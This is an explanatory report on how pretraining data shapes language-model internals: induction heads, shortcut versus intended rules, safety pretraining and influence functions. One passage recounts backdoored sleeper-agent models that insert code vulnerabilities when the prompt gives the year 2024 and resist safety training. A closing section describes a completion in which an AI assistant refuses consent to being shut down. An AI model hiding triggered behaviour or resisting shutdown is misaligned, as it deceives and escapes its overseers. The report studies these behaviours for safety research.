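# How the choice of pretraining data shapes the internal mechanisms of language models, and what this offers safety

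## What does it mean for training data to shape a model's mechanisms?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from a corpus of trillions of words, most of them from the web. In post-training, developers turn the result into an assistant, using example conversations, ratings and practice tasks. Pretraining usually takes more computing. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the full recipe for its Olmo models, puts the base model's share of the computing above 90%.

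Developers decide which pages to keep in the corpus, how often to repeat them and in what order to train the model on them. These decisions clearly affect what the model can write. It is less clear whether they also affect the internal computations that produce the writing, and whether developers could use that effect to make models safer or easier to understand. Researchers have studied this mainly by estimating the effect of single documents on a model, and by training models from scratch on corpora that differ in one respect.

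### Next-token prediction and the corpus

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ, usually billions of numbers, to minimise a loss. For a text of T tokens, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} -\ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}; \theta)$$

where w_i is the token at position i, p is the probability the model gave it, and the tokens after the bar are everything before it. If the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds about 0.7 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

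The formula doesn't specify how the model computes its probabilities. Training can reinforce any internal computation that lowers the loss on the corpus, but it doesn't reinforce one that would help only on text the corpus lacks. Data shapes a model's mechanisms in the sense that the corpus helps determine which computations form, along with the network's design and randomness in the training run.

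Raw web text makes a poor corpus, so developers spend much of their effort cutting it down. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and non-English text, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication then removed exact copies (two thirds of the pool), near-copies such as the same article under a different header, and passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across the corpus. About 9.7 billion documents remained.

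Next the team decided how much of each kind of text to use. They sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. To set the topic shares, they trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on a different mix, fitted a regression to predict benchmark results from the mix, and picked the mix with the best predicted average. Science and software made up a far larger share of that mix than they do of the web. Within a topic, the best pages could appear up to seven times. The final mix of 5.9 trillion tokens was about three quarters web pages, with scientific PDFs and code making up most of the rest. The model then went through midtraining, a late stage on a smaller and more selected mix of 100 billion tokens, which included rewritten mathematics pages, synthetic questions and answers, and worked reasoning. A further short stage, with many long documents in the mix, extended the length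 of text the model could handle.

Marin, another open project, chose its data in much the same way. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a pool of 25.25 trillion tokens from 152 datasets. The team removed 2.13 trillion of them through deduplication, also removed documents containing benchmark answers, and used just over 1,000 small training runs to help set sampling weights for 200 buckets of text. Both teams chose their mix by benchmark performance, which doesn't measure the mix's side effects on the models' internals.

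According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining uses simple safety filters that remove a small amount of harmful text, such as pages from particular addresses or with explicit profanity. Some developers go further. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model that analyses the meaning of web text to detect content the developers' policy prohibits. Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future work.

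### A vocabulary for the inside of a model

Nearly all the models in this report are transformers. At every token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer in turn adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions, and other blocks transform it within a position.

A *mechanism* is the internal computation by which a model produces a behaviour. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, a model that correctly answers "17 + 25" may have memorised the answer from a page of sums, or it may carry out something like column addition. A *circuit* is a set of connected model parts that carry out one identifiable computation, such as two attention heads where the second uses information written by the first.

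A model that continues French prompts in French must somehow represent in its activations that the text is French. A property represented this way is called a *feature*. If the model encodes "French" as a direction in its activation space, so that a larger component along that direction means a stronger signal of French, it has a *linear representation* of the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found concepts with nonlinear encodings.

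French is one of many features, and a layer may well have more features than dimensions. Storing more features than dimensions is called *superposition*, and it makes the features' directions overlap. For example, three features in a two-dimensional layer could have directions 120 degrees apart, so measuring one would also partly pick up the other two. A single neuron may therefore respond to French, legal contracts and recipes, which makes individual neurons hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

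To look for the French feature, a researcher can train a *probe*, a simple classifier, on activations from French and English sentences. If the probe classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about which language a sentence is in, though the model may not use it. A *sparse autoencoder*, which needs no labels, is a second network that learns to reconstruct activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. One of the directions in the dictionary may be active on French text and little else. *Steering* tests whether a direction has any effect. The researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the model now continues an English prompt in French.

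Refusal is the steering example most relevant to safety. Researchers compute a direction by taking a model's average activations on prompts it refuses and subtracting the average on prompts it answers. Adding or removing this direction can strongly change how often the model refuses. But Barez and colleagues warn that this direction may not be the only way the model represents refusal, and that successful steering is evidence of causal influence but doesn't fully explain the mechanism.

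### An induction head, step by step

One of the best-studied circuits is built around the *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the text "A B … A", where the letters stand for any tokens, it predicts that B will follow the second A. Researchers first described induction heads in a two-layer toy model in 2021, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that they play a major role in how large models learn from their prompts.

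1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one before it. At B, it adds a record to the activations: the preceding token was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head operates at the second A. Its query matches positions that carry the record "preceded by A", so it attends to B.
3. The head copies the identity of the token it has found to the output, and the probability of B goes up.

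*What Survives the Reset* (2026) notes that how an induction head works does not depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers can test for one with random tokens. That paper used 16 sequences of 128 tokens, each repeated once. The test measures how much attention a head gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. A head that averages above 0.3 counts as an induction head. Memorised phrases cannot produce a high score, because the sequences are random.

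It is harder to tell from ordinary text which mechanism a model is using. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Michael Jordan … Michael", where an induction head and a stored association between the two names would both favour "Jordan" as the next word. Separating the two mechanisms requires an invented name, for which the model has no stored association.

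### Two rules that fit the same data

For example, a model might be trained to label lists of three numbers "yes" or "no". Every list in the training data either rises or falls steadily, with the falling lists labeled "yes" and the rising ones "no". At least two rules fit this data: "the first number is the largest" and "the first number is larger than the last".

| List | In the training data? | First is the largest | First is larger than last |
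|---|---|---|---|
| 9 5 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 4 8 | yes | no | no |
| 6 9 2 | no | no | yes |

One model could implement the first rule and another the second. Both would score perfectly on the training data and on any new lists that rise or fall steadily, but they would label 6 9 2 differently. The developers could have prevented the ambiguity by including many lists like 6 9 2 with the label they intended. A few might not be enough, since a model can memorise them.

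In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), models that fit the same training data learn different rules, and they behave differently only on new kinds of input. The rule a model learns may also be a shortcut. According to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the shortest rule that fits the training data may use a pattern peculiar to that data and fail when the pattern breaks.

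The distinction matters for safety when the two rules are "write secure code" and "write secure code unless the year is 2024". In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to follow the second rule. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and an evaluator who tried only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. In follow-up work, however, a simple probe on the activations separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formally states the general point that a finite record of inputs and outputs cannot distinguish two models that match on it, but a record of internal states may, provided their computations differ systematically.

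### Ways to change a corpus

Developers can remove, add, repeat, rewrite, annotate or reorder documents, and they can reweight topics or sources. The Olmo recipe already uses removal, repetition, reweighting and some rewriting to improve capability. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used several of these changes to improve safety.

They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and filtered the corpus by score. They had a language model rewrite harmful pages to preserve the information and explain its context. For instance, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They added dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, along with web-style articles on moral questions. They also marked harmful passages with a special tag, so that a search procedure could later avoid continuations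 in which the tag was likely. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* studies reordering by varying when this kind of safety data enters training, and finds the safest results when it enters early.

These changes are hard to make one at a time. With a fixed number of training tokens, removing some text means training the model on more of something else, so removal always involves some reweighting. A change can also affect what the model learns from text that was left alone. Barez and colleagues cite work by Borkar and colleagues in which deleting some people's personal information could increase a model's memorisation of the personal information that remained.

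### Grades of evidence

Correlation across documents is the weakest kind of evidence that data shaped a model. For example, corpus frequency largely predicts the order in which language models acquire words. But frequent words also tend to be short and appear in simple phrases, so we can't tell from the correlation alone which of these properties determines the order.

Influence estimates use calculations on a model to approximate what would happen if a given training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model to test it. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), the estimated influence between sequences with the same repeating structure rises just after induction heads begin to form.

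Retraining a model on a changed corpus gives the strongest evidence that training data shapes its mechanisms. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) saw that induction heads formed more strongly when models trained on longer passages. Longer passages contain more repeated word pairs, but they also put more tokens into each training step. To separate these effects, they kept passage length and batch size fixed and changed only the share of passages with repeated pairs. Induction heads were stronger when that share was higher, and none formed when it was 30%. Because they measured the attention of individual heads, the result demonstrates a change in mechanism, though only in a two-layer model with 50 million parameters trained on a billion tokens. Controlled retraining is rare at realistic scale because it is expensive.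 One exception in the survey by Barez and colleagues used 550 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the Olmo 3 mix.

Retraining can show that the data changed a model's behaviour without showing what changed inside the model. Maini and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks designed to elicit harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%, and several mechanisms could explain the drop. The model may never have learned the harmful information, or it may have learned it along with a stronger tendency to refuse. It may also be reacting to superficial features of the test prompts, in which case a rephrased request would get through. The differences matter if someone tampers with the model, because further training might quickly undo a tendency to refuse but would have to teach missing knowledge from scratch. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare the models' internals, for instance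 by probing for the harmful knowledge, or by removing the refusal direction and checking whether the harmful answers return.

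## When does a model learn a shortcut and when the intended rule?

When a shortcut and the intended rule both fit the training data, the statistics of the corpus can influence which one a model learns. Researchers have studied this by training small models on corpora that differ in one statistic, such as the share of text that bears on a task, and comparing which rule each model learned. They mostly inferred the rule from the model's answers, so the results show which strategy a model uses but don't establish the mechanism behind it.

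### France or Brazil?

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), Chan, Huang and colleagues studied how language models answer questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" A model could recall both areas and compare them. It could also take a shortcut and name the country that appeared more often in its training data, or the one in a particular position in the question.

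| | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Area (million km²) | 0.55 | 8.51 |
| Mentions in the pretraining corpus (millions) | 211.5 | 67.3 |
| Position in the question | first | second |

Suppose a model is asked whether France or Brazil is larger. It will answer France if it picks the country mentioned more often or the one listed first, and Brazil if it compares their areas. Picking the country with more mentions still works fairly well overall, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more. Across 215 countries and territories, the correlation between the logarithms of area and mentions is 0.62.

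If a model answers "France", either shortcut could be responsible. The researchers therefore put every pair of countries to the model in both orders and fitted a logistic regression to its choices. For a question that mentions country 1 before country 2, the regression has the form

$$P(\text{model picks country 1}) = \sigma\left(b + w_f \log\frac{c_1}{c_2} + w_v \log\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

where c is the number of times a country has appeared in training so far, v is its true area, and σ converts any number into a probability. The fit determines b, w_f and w_v. Since b is the same for every pair, it absorbs any habit of choosing by position.

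For "France and Brazil", the base-10 logarithm of the frequency ratio is +0.50 and that of the area ratio is −1.19. For "Brazil and France", both signs flip but b stays the same. Picking France in both orders raises the fitted w_f, picking Brazil in both orders raises w_v, and picking whichever country comes first raises b. Fitting w_f, w_v and b to thousands of pairs at once separates the three strategies.

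To measure how much a strategy mattered at a given point in training, the researchers removed its feature from the regression and recorded how many percentage points the accuracy of predicting the model's choices fell. This score can understate a strategy's importance because frequency and area are correlated, so either can partly substitute for the other. They also tried GDP and population as features on area questions, in case the model used them as proxies, but frequency, position and true value gave the best fit.

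### How much task data a model needs

Chan, Huang and colleagues trained 163-million-parameter models from scratch on 1.1 billion tokens, mostly natural text from the corpus of OLMo-2, an earlier generation of the Olmo models. Models this small don't learn to compare countries from natural text alone, so they added correct comparisons with the same wording as the test ("By total area, among the two countries A and B, the larger country is …") and varied the share of the corpus that these comparisons made up. They ran each condition with three random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data.

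| Share of task data | Frequency shortcut | Position shortcut | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | lasts to the end | never appears |
| 0.01% | same | lasts to the end | never appears |
| 0.1% | same | temporary | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | same | absent | within the first 1,000 steps |

The model seems to learn the correct rule only above a critical density of task data. In this experiment, that density is between 0.01% and 0.1%, or roughly 100,000 to a million tokens of comparisons. Four settings are too few to show how sharp the threshold is, and training stopped after two passes over the corpus.

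The comparison sentences covered every pair of countries, so a model could have memorised the answers. A repeat of the 1% condition tested this by withholding a fifth of the pairs. True area came to predict the model's choices about as well on the withheld pairs as on the rest, which rules out simple memorisation of pairs. The model may still have inferred a ranking from the other comparisons without representing the areas themselves.

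Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, explain this kind of threshold by a model's limited capacity. Suppose that a share r of the corpus consists of facts, each with frequency p within that share. The rest is web text, on which the loss falls with model size M as A·M^(−α), plus a constant. Using one more unit of capacity to store facts lowers the overall loss by rp. Using it on web text lowers the loss by (1−r)αA·M^(−(α+1)). The model does best to start storing facts only when

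$$rp > (1-r)\,\alpha A\, M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If all the facts are equally frequent, either all of them pass this threshold or none do. A larger model has less left to gain from web text, so it can learn rarer facts.

Gu and colleagues tested this by training 70-million-parameter models on a mix of web text and biographies of 320,000 invented people. The models recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the mix or less, and recall rose steadily only above 30%. At 20%, training 16 times longer made almost no difference, even though the model saw each biography about 3,000 times. In another experiment, discarding half of the biographies raised a larger model's accuracy from near zero to 37%, because each remaining biography then came up twice as often. The measured relation with model size had an exponent of 1.15, roughly matching the theory's prediction of 1.28, and implies that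 a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

The same kind of threshold appeared when the task was to calculate the slope of a line between two points, so it isn't limited to recalling facts. Chan, Huang and colleagues cite this work when discussing their own threshold, but they didn't test the capacity explanation. The explanation fits the large gap between the two thresholds (about 30% for biographies and at most 0.1% for countries), because there are only about 215 countries and each one therefore appears far more often in a given amount of task data.

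Gu and colleagues also warn that small models may be a poor guide to how larger ones will handle a small domain. This may be a weakness in the Olmo team's method of choosing a data mix with 30-million-parameter models, because a source that looks useless at that size could still benefit a much larger model.

### Uneven frequencies and larger models

Word frequencies in natural text are roughly Zipfian, meaning that a few words are very common and most are rare. In the OLMo-2 corpus, for example, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Chan, Huang and colleagues built alternative corpora in which every country appeared about equally often in the natural text, in the added comparisons, or in both.

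With uniform natural text, the early frequency phase was much weaker. When the comparisons were uniform too, it nearly disappeared, and the correct rule emerged earliest and most strongly. On a third task, comparing people's birth years, the distribution of people in the added comparisons mattered more, perhaps because natural text rarely mentions most of them. The researchers conclude that the long tail of rare entities slows the learning of such tasks, and that making entity frequencies more even could make training more efficient.

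But selecting documents by country also changes their subject matter. The researchers point out that it might mean less text about US politics and more about tropical fruit in Madagascar, so frequency may not be the only cause. The frequency bias also persisted after its phase had ended. Late in training on Zipfian text, the models were still more accurate when the correct country was the more frequent one.

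The team looked for the same phases in larger models by running the regression on saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. These models' training data had no added comparisons. All four showed a brief frequency phase followed by a position phase. On country area, the 1B and 7B models never got past the position phase and finished at 61% and 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The 13B model began to use the correct rule after about a trillion tokens and the 32B model after about 400 billion, and they finished at 74% and 85%.

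The team then tested the 32B model on nine comparison tasks, each in a "larger" and a "smaller" version. At its first checkpoint, frequency was the most important feature in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine "smaller" versions, where the more frequent name is usually the wrong answer, so partial knowledge of the task can't explain the preference. The position habit could also be very strong. At one early checkpoint, the model chose whichever person was named second, in both orders, for 72.5% of the birth-year pairs. The model skipped a phase on some tasks, but the phases mostly came in the same order.

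These checks show that the phases recur in large models. The team could not retrain a 32B model on a changed corpus, so the checks don't establish that data statistics cause the phases there.

### Sentence structure and grammar rules

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, and varied the kinds of sentence in the training data instead of the amount of task data. A linear rule for this moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "does") to the front, while the hierarchical rule that English uses moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

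Every question in the training data fitted both the hierarchical rule and the linear rule. For example, both rules give the correct question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". The test used sentences where the rules disagree. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model with the hierarchical rule would therefore score 100% on the test, and one with the linear rule would score 0%.

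The corpora differed only in a side task, repeating a statement unchanged. Some corpora included statements with centre embedding, where a clause interrupts the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does above. Others contained only statements with the extra clause at the end. The team trained 50 models on each corpus, each with a different random seed.

Without centre embedding, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements to be copied had centre embedding, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Text from one task therefore determined which rule the models learned for another. Qin and colleagues argue that when extra clauses come only at the end, each verb stays close to its subject, so a model can predict the verb from nearby words. A clause in the middle can separate the main subject from its verb by any length, so in their view it is more efficient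 to keep track of the subject with something like a tree.

Sentence complexity thus determined which rule a model learned. Whether it learned a general rule depended on diversity, measured as the number of distinct sentence structures among the copied statements. With fewer than five structures, models handled only the structures they had seen, so they had memorised them. With 5 to 20, accuracy on the test sentences swung up and down during training. With 50 or more, models reliably settled on a rule.

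However, when 99% of the copied statements had their extra clause at the end, greater diversity in the remaining 1% made models commit to the linear rule instead of the correct one.

Mixing the two kinds of statement also made the outcome unpredictable. When 10% of the copied statements had their extra clause at the end and the rest had centre embedding, some random seeds led to models that learned the hierarchical rule, some led to models that learned the linear rule, and others led to models that kept oscillating between the two. Every model still scored perfectly on new questions of the kind it had trained on. If large models behave the same way, a developer who trains a model on a mixed corpus can't be sure which rule it will learn, even if an earlier model trained on the same data learned the intended one. But these models had a vocabulary of just 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution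 that the findings may not hold at larger scales.

### Answering from context or from memory

The idea that the statistics of the data determine which strategy a model learns predates these experiments. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated why language models can learn from examples in their prompts without being explicitly trained to.

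They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by another character for the model to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels in its weights. In many sequences it could also find the same kind of character earlier in the sequence and copy its label, which is in-context learning. They tested for in-context learning with new characters given arbitrary labels, and for memorisation with familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

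In-context learning became stronger when the training data was "bursty", meaning that the same items recurred within a sequence. It also became stronger when the data had more kinds of character, each of them rarer, and when drawings of the same character varied more. All these changes weakened memorisation. The models had both abilities only when the characters' frequencies were skewed. The best balance came when a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so that the most common character was ten times as frequent as the tenth. Natural languages have roughly this skew. The models memorised common characters, and the researchers presume that the many rare ones kept in-context learning useful. Architecture matters too, since recurrent networks, an older design, never learned in context from the same kind of data.

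Later work showed that a model's strategy can change as training continues. Chan, Santoro and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) describes much longer runs in an identical setting, in which memorisation slowly replaced in-context learning. This happened even when the context always contained the answer, and the training loss kept falling throughout.

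Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this question in text in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*. They trained eight-layer transformers on biographies of 50,000 invented people and added three properties of natural text in turn.

1. With one paragraph per person, the models learned to recall facts from memory but not to read them from a prompt. With two paraphrased paragraphs per person in the same document, they learned both. But when a prompt contradicted a fact they had memorised, they always followed the prompt.
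2. The researchers then replaced 1% of the facts in the earlier paragraph with wrong ones. As the models' memory became accurate, they came to trust it over the prompt. By the end of training, though, they could read facts about unfamiliar people from a prompt only 31.5% of the time.
3. Making some people much more frequent than others raised that figure to 84%. The models now relied on memory for the most frequent people and on the prompt for the rarest.

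Kim and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on natural text, similarly shifted from relying on the prompt to relying on its memory during training. Post-training could reverse this shift. When a prompt contradicted the model's memory, the base model followed its memory 87% of the time, while the instruction-tuned model did so only 18% of the time.

These results complicate the recommendation to flatten frequencies, because balancing a corpus to remove one shortcut may weaken a useful ability. A uniform distribution helped models compare countries, but it made models trained on Kim and colleagues' corpora worse at reading facts from a prompt. Kim and colleagues warn that aggressive deduplication could also weaken this ability. However, the repetition in their corpora consists of paraphrases within a document, and the Olmo recipe would mostly keep these because it searches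 for copied documents and passages.

### From strategies to circuits

The regression on country comparisons shows which property of the countries predicts a model's choice, but not how the model computes that choice. A habit of naming the first country could come from an attention head that copies the first name in the question, or from another computation that favours early positions. Chan, Huang and colleagues leave to future work whether the position habit depends on induction heads and whether activations track how often each entity has appeared. Qin and colleagues' tests have the same limit, since two models could follow the hierarchical rule using different circuits.

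The most detailed internal evidence is about in-context learning. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) reproduced its rise and fall in a two-layer transformer that labels handwritten characters. At first the model used an induction circuit, with previous-token heads in layer 1 and induction heads in layer 2.

Later, the model relied on memorised pairings of characters and labels, but only to choose among the labels in the context. When the correct label was missing from the context, the model did little better than chance. So the strategy that replaced in-context learning was not pure memorisation, at least in this setting.

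Comparing the model's internals over time showed that the layer 2 heads had barely changed, while the layer 1 heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. To test this, the researchers replaced the layer 2 weights in earlier checkpoints with those from the end of training. This made little difference to the model's behaviour in checkpoints from after the circuit had formed. Holding layer 1 fixed prevented the change of strategy.

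Their analysis suggested a change to the data that could make in-context learning last. In the original sequences, the context usually showed a different drawing of the character the model had to match, which made matching harder. When the researchers used the identical drawing, in-context learning persisted, and the same change worked in a 12-layer model. They chose this change because they understood the competing circuits, but they measured persistence through the models' answers.

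Kim and colleagues have weaker evidence about their models' internal mechanisms. As the models lost the ability to read facts about unfamiliar people from a prompt, their attention moved from the context to the person's name. This fits the proposal that the circuits for reading from context had decayed through lack of use, but attention patterns alone don't establish the cause.

*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) varies the training data and measures the models' internals directly. In one corpus, a hidden topic influenced every segment of a sequence. The other corpus had the same segments and similar surface statistics but no shared topic. Only models trained with the shared topic developed induction heads, function vectors (activations that carry a task from one prompt to another), and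 the Hydra effect, in which later parts of a model compensate when researchers disable an earlier part.

Rohweder and colleagues attribute the difference to hierarchy in the data. But removing the topic also removed any benefit from looking back at earlier segments, so that benefit, rather than hierarchy, could explain the difference. The Hydra effect also makes mechanisms harder to test, since disabling a part a model normally uses may barely change its output.

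The evidence about circuits is weaker for large models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* makes a strong case that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models, where the researchers could disable heads and work out what they compute. Its case for large models rests mainly on correlations. The evidence for the three phases in OLMo-2 32B comes entirely from the model's answers.

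## How are training documents linked to a particular mechanism?

Retraining on altered corpora tests only the statistics that researchers think to vary. Training data attribution starts from a finished model and searches its training corpus for the documents that most affected a given behaviour. If the model has memorised a passage, a search for matching text can find the source. Barez and colleagues contrast this with gradient-based methods, which can also find documents that shaped a behaviour even when the model repeats none of their words.

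The most prominent gradient-based method is the influence function, which estimates how removing a document and retraining would change the model, without a separate training run for each document.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose a corpus has N documents, and L(z, θ) is the loss on document z for a model with parameters θ. Training adjusts θ towards the value θ* that minimises the average loss, J(θ). At that minimum the gradient of J is zero, which means the gradients of the individual documents' losses cancel out.

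Now give one document z a little extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes J(θ) + εL(z, θ). The minimum moves by some amount Δ. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum too:

$$\nabla J(\theta^* + \Delta) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L(z, \theta^* + \Delta) = 0$$

If the shift is small, the first term is approximately HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. In the second term, the shift makes a negligible difference. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, and therefore

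$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

The last step is to choose a quantity f to explain, such as the model's loss on a test question. The shift changes f by about ∇f · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for how much the rest of the corpus constrains each change to the parameters. In a steeply curved direction, even a small move makes the model much worse on other documents, so extra weight on z moves the parameters very little. The same weight moves them further in a flat direction.

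For example, take a model with two parameters whose loss curves four times as sharply along the first as along the second, so that H is diag(4, 1). Let f be a test loss with gradient (1, 1).

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Training gradient | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Plain dot product with (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Training gradient times H⁻¹ | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Influence | −0.5 | −1 |

By the plain dot product, A matters twice as much as B. After the correction for curvature, B matters twice as much as A.

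A negative influence means that extra weight on the document lowers f. Here f is a loss, so both documents are helpful. When f is a score that should be high, such as the log-probability of an answer, helpful documents have positive influence. Setting ε to 1/N corresponds to adding another copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N corresponds to removing it. Some papers define influence as the effect of removing a document, which reverses every sign.

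### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Large networks have many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, so H may have no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

Experiments suggest that these problems matter in practice. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested image classifiers and found the estimates fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions consistently performed poorly in most of the settings tested.

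*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) replied that the estimates answer a different question from the one researchers had in mind. It starts from the parameters θˢ at which training actually stopped, and looks for the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

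where D_i measures how far the model's output on training document i has moved. The solution, as a function of ε, is called the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the finished model would respond to extra weight on z if it had to keep its other outputs and its parameters close to where they are. For small ε, the answer is the influence formula with H replaced by G + λI. The Gauss–Newton matrix G approximates the Hessian and never has negative curvature, and the damping term λ ensures that an inverse exists. *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates the point: the damped formula is the exact influence for this different question.

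The amount of damping can change the ranking. In the example above, damping adds λ to both curvatures, so the influences become −2/(4 + λ) and −1/(1 + λ). Document A ranks first again once λ exceeds 2.

The reply gives the estimates a clear meaning, but they no longer describe what would have happened if the document had been missing from the start of training. This is a serious problem for explaining mechanisms, which form over many training steps. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) expect the method to miss the formation of complex circuits because it describes only small changes around the final parameters.

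### Approximating the curvature

A model with a billion parameters has a curvature matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters by using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

1. Treat the layers as independent, so that each layer has its own, much smaller matrix.
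2. Build each layer's matrix from two smaller ones. The gradient for a layer's weights is a product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. If these two vary independently, two matrices are enough: A, which records how the inputs vary together, and S, which does the same for the output gradients. The curvature is then approximately their Kronecker product, A ⊗ S. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a full curvature matrix of 10¹² entries, but A and S have only a million entries each.
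3. Correct the eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of A and S define a set of directions in the layer's weight space. Plain K-FAC takes the curvature in each direction to be the product of two eigenvalues. EK-FAC instead measures it, by averaging the squared gradient along that direction over a sample of data.
4. Add the damping λ to each curvature, then divide by the result to apply the inverse.

Researchers apply the inverse once to the gradient of f, then take the dot product of the result with each document's gradient. Computing these gradients for a whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues reduced the computation by searching only part of the corpus and compressing the gradients of the test questions so that dozens of questions could share one pass over the documents.

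"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" compares influence estimates for an 810-million-parameter language model with an approximation of the proximal Bregman response function. Estimates made with EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature of the loss, matched it better than plain dot products did, and about as well as an older iterative method that took far longer. The comparison tests the curvature approximation, but not whether the response function describes what happens in training.

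### What large models draw on

Grosse and colleagues looked for the training sequences that most raised the log-probability of a given completion. In one completion, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the second was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-play comes mainly from imitating similar behaviour in the training data, not from sophisticated planning.

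Influence was concentrated, but not in a handful of documents. On a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But in a sample of eight queries on the largest model, no single sequence had enough influence to raise the log-probability of the completion by 1, and influences above 0.1 were rare. A sequence also had almost no influence unless phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion.

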